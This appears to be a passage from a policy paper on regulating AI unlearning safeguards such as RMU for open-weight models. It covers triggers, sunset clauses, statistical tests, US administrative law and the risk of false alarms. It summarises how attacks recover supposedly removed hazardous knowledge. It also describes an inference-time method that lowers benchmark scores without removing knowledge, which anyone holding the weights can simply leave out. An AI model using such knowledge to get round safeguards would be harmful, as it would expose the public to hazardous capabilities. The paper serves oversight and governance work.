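The laboratory also has to allow for the limited number of questions. With $n$ questions, and ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the other two scores, the 95% margin of error is about

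$$m = \frac{1.96}{a_0 - c}\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n}}$$

For the RMU result, 150 questions would give a margin of 20 points. The true share would almost certainly be above 70%, well over the trigger. If another technique on the same model had a measured share of 60%, the same test could not show whether the true share was above 50%. Reducing the margin to ten points would take more than 600 questions. Confirming a gross failure therefore takes fewer questions than confirming a borderline one.

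An agency that chose the threshold after seeing the result could reach whatever conclusion it preferred. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design limits the validity of what governments learn from experimental rules. The agency should therefore publish the question format, the attack budget and the statistical test before it lists anything, but keep the dangerous questions secret.

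Paragraph 4 also separates the laboratory that measures the failure from the agency that acts on it. McCray and colleagues found this separation in all five of their successful cases. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. Developers and officials could similarly resist findings against a developer's favourite technique.

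The retirement still needs an official act. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) covers clauses that end a law when some event occurs, and classifies them by how much legal certainty they offer. Formal clauses depend on a public authority's announcement in an official source. Non-formal clauses may depend on private actors and unpublished information, and Gangur doubts whether they are legal. A clause that retired a technique as soon as a critical paper appeared would be close to non-formal, since developers could not know which papers counted. A notice in the official gazette gives them a definite date.

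The duty to report in paragraph 7 will probably work badly on its own. For years, the US drug regulator relied on doctors to report side effects of approved medicines. According to McCray and colleagues, a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and take the time to report the problem. A developer whose safeguard fails has even more reason not to report it. Anyone can therefore file a report under paragraph 4, and a developer who conceals a failure loses the protection of paragraph 9.

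### RMU on the calendar

Suppose first that the clause had no entry test and that the agency listed RMU for open-weight release on 1 April 2024, soon after Li and colleagues published it. Suppose also that developers released one RMU-protected open-weight model on the first of every month, starting in May. The releases are invented, but the research dates are real.

The first published failure, in July 2024, showed a recovery share of 74%, which meets a 50% trigger but not a 75% one. The calculation below uses the broader results of September 2024 and starts on 30 September. After 60 days for replication, the notice of failure falls on 29 November 2024, and disallowance follows 180 days later, on 28 May 2025. Starting in July would make both dates two months earlier.

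For comparison, a five-year review without a trigger would open on 1 April 2029. If it took as long as NIST's withdrawal of SP 800-102, it would end in November of that year, and the same 180-day phase-out would follow.

| Schedule | RMU no longer accepted for open weights from | Models released under it | Of these, released after the September 2024 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year review | 14 May 2030 | 73 | 68 |
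| Lapse after two years, without a trigger | 1 April 2026 | 23 | 18 |
| Trigger, then 60 and 180 days | 28 May 2025 | 13 | 8 |
| Trigger, with releases suspended on the day of the report | 30 September 2024 | 5 | 0 |
| Entry test | Never accepted | 0 | 0 |

Under the five-year review, RMU would still be approved in December 2026, with 32 models already released and the review more than two years away.

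The trigger does much better, but the draft still has a fault. Eight of the 13 models came out after researchers had published the September attacks, two during replication and six during the phase-out. The fault comes from copying NIST's "deprecated" status too closely. That status lets data owners accept a risk to their own data, whereas a developer who publishes a model with a broken safeguard accepts a risk on behalf of everyone else.

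A phase-out makes sense for a company that needs time to replace a safeguard on its own servers, but a developer that has not yet published its weights can wait. Paragraph 5 therefore needs another sentence: "For open-weight release, the Agency suspends the technique when it accepts a report as complete, and disallows it on the date of the notice." If the agency had accepted the September report on the day it arrived, the added sentence would have limited the releases to five.

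The entry test would have prevented even those, because RMU could not have qualified before March 2025, and by then it had failed repeatedly. A trigger is still necessary for techniques that fail after passing the test. LLMU, for example, lasted 13 months, so it might have passed a 12-month test if the teams hired to attack it had been unlucky or careless.

The simulation assumes that researchers would have published on the same dates regardless of the law. A real mandate would probably have led more of them to study RMU. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little incentive to study a decision that looks permanent, and that a planned review creates demand for the evidence. But developers might have published less about their versions of RMU, which would have slowed critics' research.

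Each kind of interface needs its own retirement timetable, much as NIST retired SHA-1 one use at a time. A fine-tuning attack counts only against interfaces that let customers fine-tune the model. The agency could have disallowed RMU for services with fine-tuning in May 2025 and kept it on the list for services that accept only prompts, until someone reported a sufficiently strong prompting attack or the entry lapsed. To do this, it would need separate entries for the two kinds of service, which the draft does not provide.

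### Models already released

Whatever the schedule, the agency cannot recall models published before the suspension. It can order a developer to stop offering the weights for download, tell hosting companies which models are affected, and keep a public register of them. These steps reduce the number of new copies but do nothing about existing ones.

The developer of a model behind an interface can install another safeguard within the 180 days or restrict the service. When NIST retired DES, it completed product tests already under contract, which was fair to suppliers who had spent money in good faith. The clause should not make the same exception for open-weight models, because a developer whose model is still under assessment by the agency can avoid permanent harm by not releasing it.

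Paragraph 9 protects developers from punishment for relying on the list, but they cannot ignore what they learn afterwards, so the agency can still order them to warn users or replace a safeguard. The paragraph leaves open whether someone harmed by the model could sue. The legislature should settle this itself, because a developer might otherwise argue in court that following an official list proves it took reasonable care.

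### Limits on the agency's powers

In the United States, an agency can amend such a list only if Congress has given it that power. Courts ask whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The phrase "cheaply recover hazardous knowledge" gives little guidance, so a statute would be safer if it described the kinds of knowledge and required the agency to weigh the cost of recovery, the type of release and the benefits of the model. Courts are also wary of giving public power to private bodies, so the laboratory should only report its measurement, and the agency should check the procedure and issue the notice.

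The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. This process often takes much longer than 60 days. The agency could take comments on the threshold and its consequences when it first adopts the clause. Each later notice would then apply an existing rule to new facts, although a developer might argue in court that the notice was itself a new rule.

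Agencies also sometimes act quickly by issuing a temporary regulation with immediate effect and proposing a permanent one at the same time, so that the public can comment on the permanent one while the temporary one is in force (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). An agency needs good cause to skip public comment before the temporary regulation takes effect. The imminent release of model weights that nobody can recall seems a reasonable cause, but the agency would have to defend it case by case.

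The same Act of 1946 lets interested people petition an agency to change a rule, and the agency must give reasons if it refuses. Researchers who had broken a listed technique could use this right even without paragraph 4, but the Act sets no 60-day limit for an answer.

A federal regulation that incorporates a private standard normally covers only the edition the agency approved, so if the rule referred to a benchmark "as updated from time to time", later versions might have no legal force. The agency should publish the list and the test as its own documents and amend them itself, even when it copies most of the content from researchers.

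Good-faith developers already have some protection against retroactive rules. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), which Gersen cites, the Supreme Court held that courts will not assume an agency has the power to act retroactively unless Congress granted it. Paragraph 9 makes this protection explicit and adds the exception for concealment.

### Lobbying and accidental lapse

Paragraph 6 is a sunset clause. According to Gersen, such a clause differs from a permanent rule only in what happens if no one acts. Critics fear that each renewal invites lobbying, and a company that sells a listed technique would have a reason to lobby the agency every two years.

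Gersen finds the overall effect ambiguous. A temporary benefit is worth less than a permanent one, so each group should spend less lobbying for it, but the lower price also lets smaller groups compete. Lobbyists who have to seek renewal may be more honest, because officials can punish them next time for false claims. Congress has a mixed record on renewals. It extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, yet let a ban on some assault weapons lapse in 2004.

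Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes the claim that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a study of American states that found benefits when the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice. Without these conditions, he writes, expiry dates become symbolic. WFD's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* similarly argues that emergency laws need good drafting and a substantive review as well as an end date.

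These findings are compatible. An expiry date does not produce information, so a legislature that renews a law using the old evidence learns nothing. Gersen expects temporary laws to work best when outside research can develop in the meantime, as it can in unlearning. Paragraph 6 therefore requires evidence from new attacks, and the listing fee pays for them. An agency could still commission weak attacks to keep a popular technique on the list, but publishing the attack budget would at least let outsiders see this.

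An accidental lapse is a more practical worry. In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Ollerenshaw (2022) criticised a British bill that set an expiry date for a large body of law inherited from the EU. She warned that officials working to an arbitrary deadline might repeal necessary measures by mistake and create loopholes.

In the illustrative clause, a lapse removes a convenient way of showing compliance but leaves the duty in place. If an overworked agency missed a date, developers could therefore face a greater burden, but they would not be free to release unprotected models. The effect of a lapse also influences who wants renewal. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on how acceptable the underlying permanent policy is to key legislators, rather than on the temporary law itself. If a lapse ended all requirements, developers who disliked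 safeguards would gain by blocking renewal. Under paragraph 8 they would face stricter requirements instead, so they have a reason to bring the agency evidence and to press for an easy test.

Paragraph 8 is the hardest part of the clause to defend politically. When the list is empty, as it might be at first, a developer has to prove its own case or keep the weights private. Small developers and academic groups may lack the money to do either usefully. The agency could exempt models that show little hazardous knowledge before any safeguard is applied, since unlearning would have little to remove. For more capable models, the alternative to this requirement is to accept a technique known to fail.

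### Investment and false alarms

Developers may not invest in a safeguard that could lose its approval within two years. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make people comply with a rule that may soon disappear. They speculate that firms would rather have a badly conceived rule than one whose changes upset their plans. American tax credits for renewable energy, for example, came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, and the uncertainty slowed long-term investment.

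The interval should therefore depend on how much work it takes to replace the safeguard. Two years is tolerable for unlearning, but replacing a filter means training a new model, so a listed filter should have a longer interval. It would also need a different trigger, such as a fall in the number of tokens needed to teach a model the missing material.

Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that legal certainty does not require laws to stay the same, and that some temporary uncertainty can provide more certainty in the long run. This argument is persuasive only if people can anticipate what will change. A developer cannot learn from the clause when a technique will fail, but can learn in advance what evidence would retire it and how long the developer would have to respond.

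False alarms could retire useful methods, or at least interrupt their use. Under the amended paragraph 5, a single report suspends open-weight releases before anyone has repeated the attack. Let $p$ be the chance that a report is correct, $H$ the harm from releasing a model with a broken safeguard, and $D$ the cost of delaying a model whose safeguard works. Suspension is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)D$$

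If the delay is a tenth as bad as the harm, $p$ only has to exceed one in eleven, about 9%. The figures are invented, and people will disagree, especially about $H$, but publication can't be reversed the way a two-month delay can.

Competitors could abuse such a generous rule. Six unfounded reports a year, each suspending a technique for 60 days, would suspend it for 360 days. The agency should accept a report as complete only if it includes the code, settings and raw results, and should reject repeat reports of an attack that has already failed replication. If the laboratory cannot repeat the attack within 60 days, the suspension should end. But if a backlog kept the laboratory from testing the attack in time, a broken technique would be required again by default, so the agency needs a second laboratory available.

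A developer can also keep using a disallowed technique as one layer among several, since a method with a recovery share of 55% may still delay some attackers. But the developer can't rely on that technique alone to show compliance.

### Requiring a result instead

A legislature could avoid most of this procedure by requiring a result and letting developers choose the method, because the agency would then have no list of techniques to amend if RMU failed.

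The rule would still have to specify how to measure the result, and that measure can also become outdated, as happened with American limits on particles in the air. According to McCray and colleagues, the Environmental Protection Agency first measured all suspended particles because people worried about visible black smoke. After later studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the agency changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. A factory could have met the original standard while emitting too many of the smaller, more harmful particles.

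WMDP, the benchmark that made RMU look successful, is becoming outdated in a similar way. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still treats a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger forgetting, two years after researchers showed how misleading that can be. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a lower score may have little to do with removing knowledge. Its method redirects a model's internal activity while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the computer security score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

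This method would satisfy a rule that required a score below 30%, even for open weights, although anyone who downloaded them could leave out the redirection. The rule would need to measure recovery instead of the initial score, and to update its set of attacks as researchers found better ones. It would then have an entry test, a trigger and a review date for the test.

There are still strong arguments for requiring a result instead of a technique. A developer whose safeguard broke would be in breach at once, instead of having 240 days from the report to the end of the phase-out. The developer could also adopt a better technique without waiting a year for the agency to list it. The illustrative clause already depends on a measured result, the recovery share, and an agency that could measure this for every model before release would have little need for a list of techniques.

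Few agencies could run the test on every model from every developer, because it needs secret questions and skilled attackers. Listing a technique lets an agency test it once and then accept it for many models. But a technique approved on one model may fail on another, as KUnBR's results suggest. The agency should therefore test each open-weight model even if its technique is on the list, because a mistake there is permanent. It can rely more on the list for models behind an interface, where a company can still correct a mistake.
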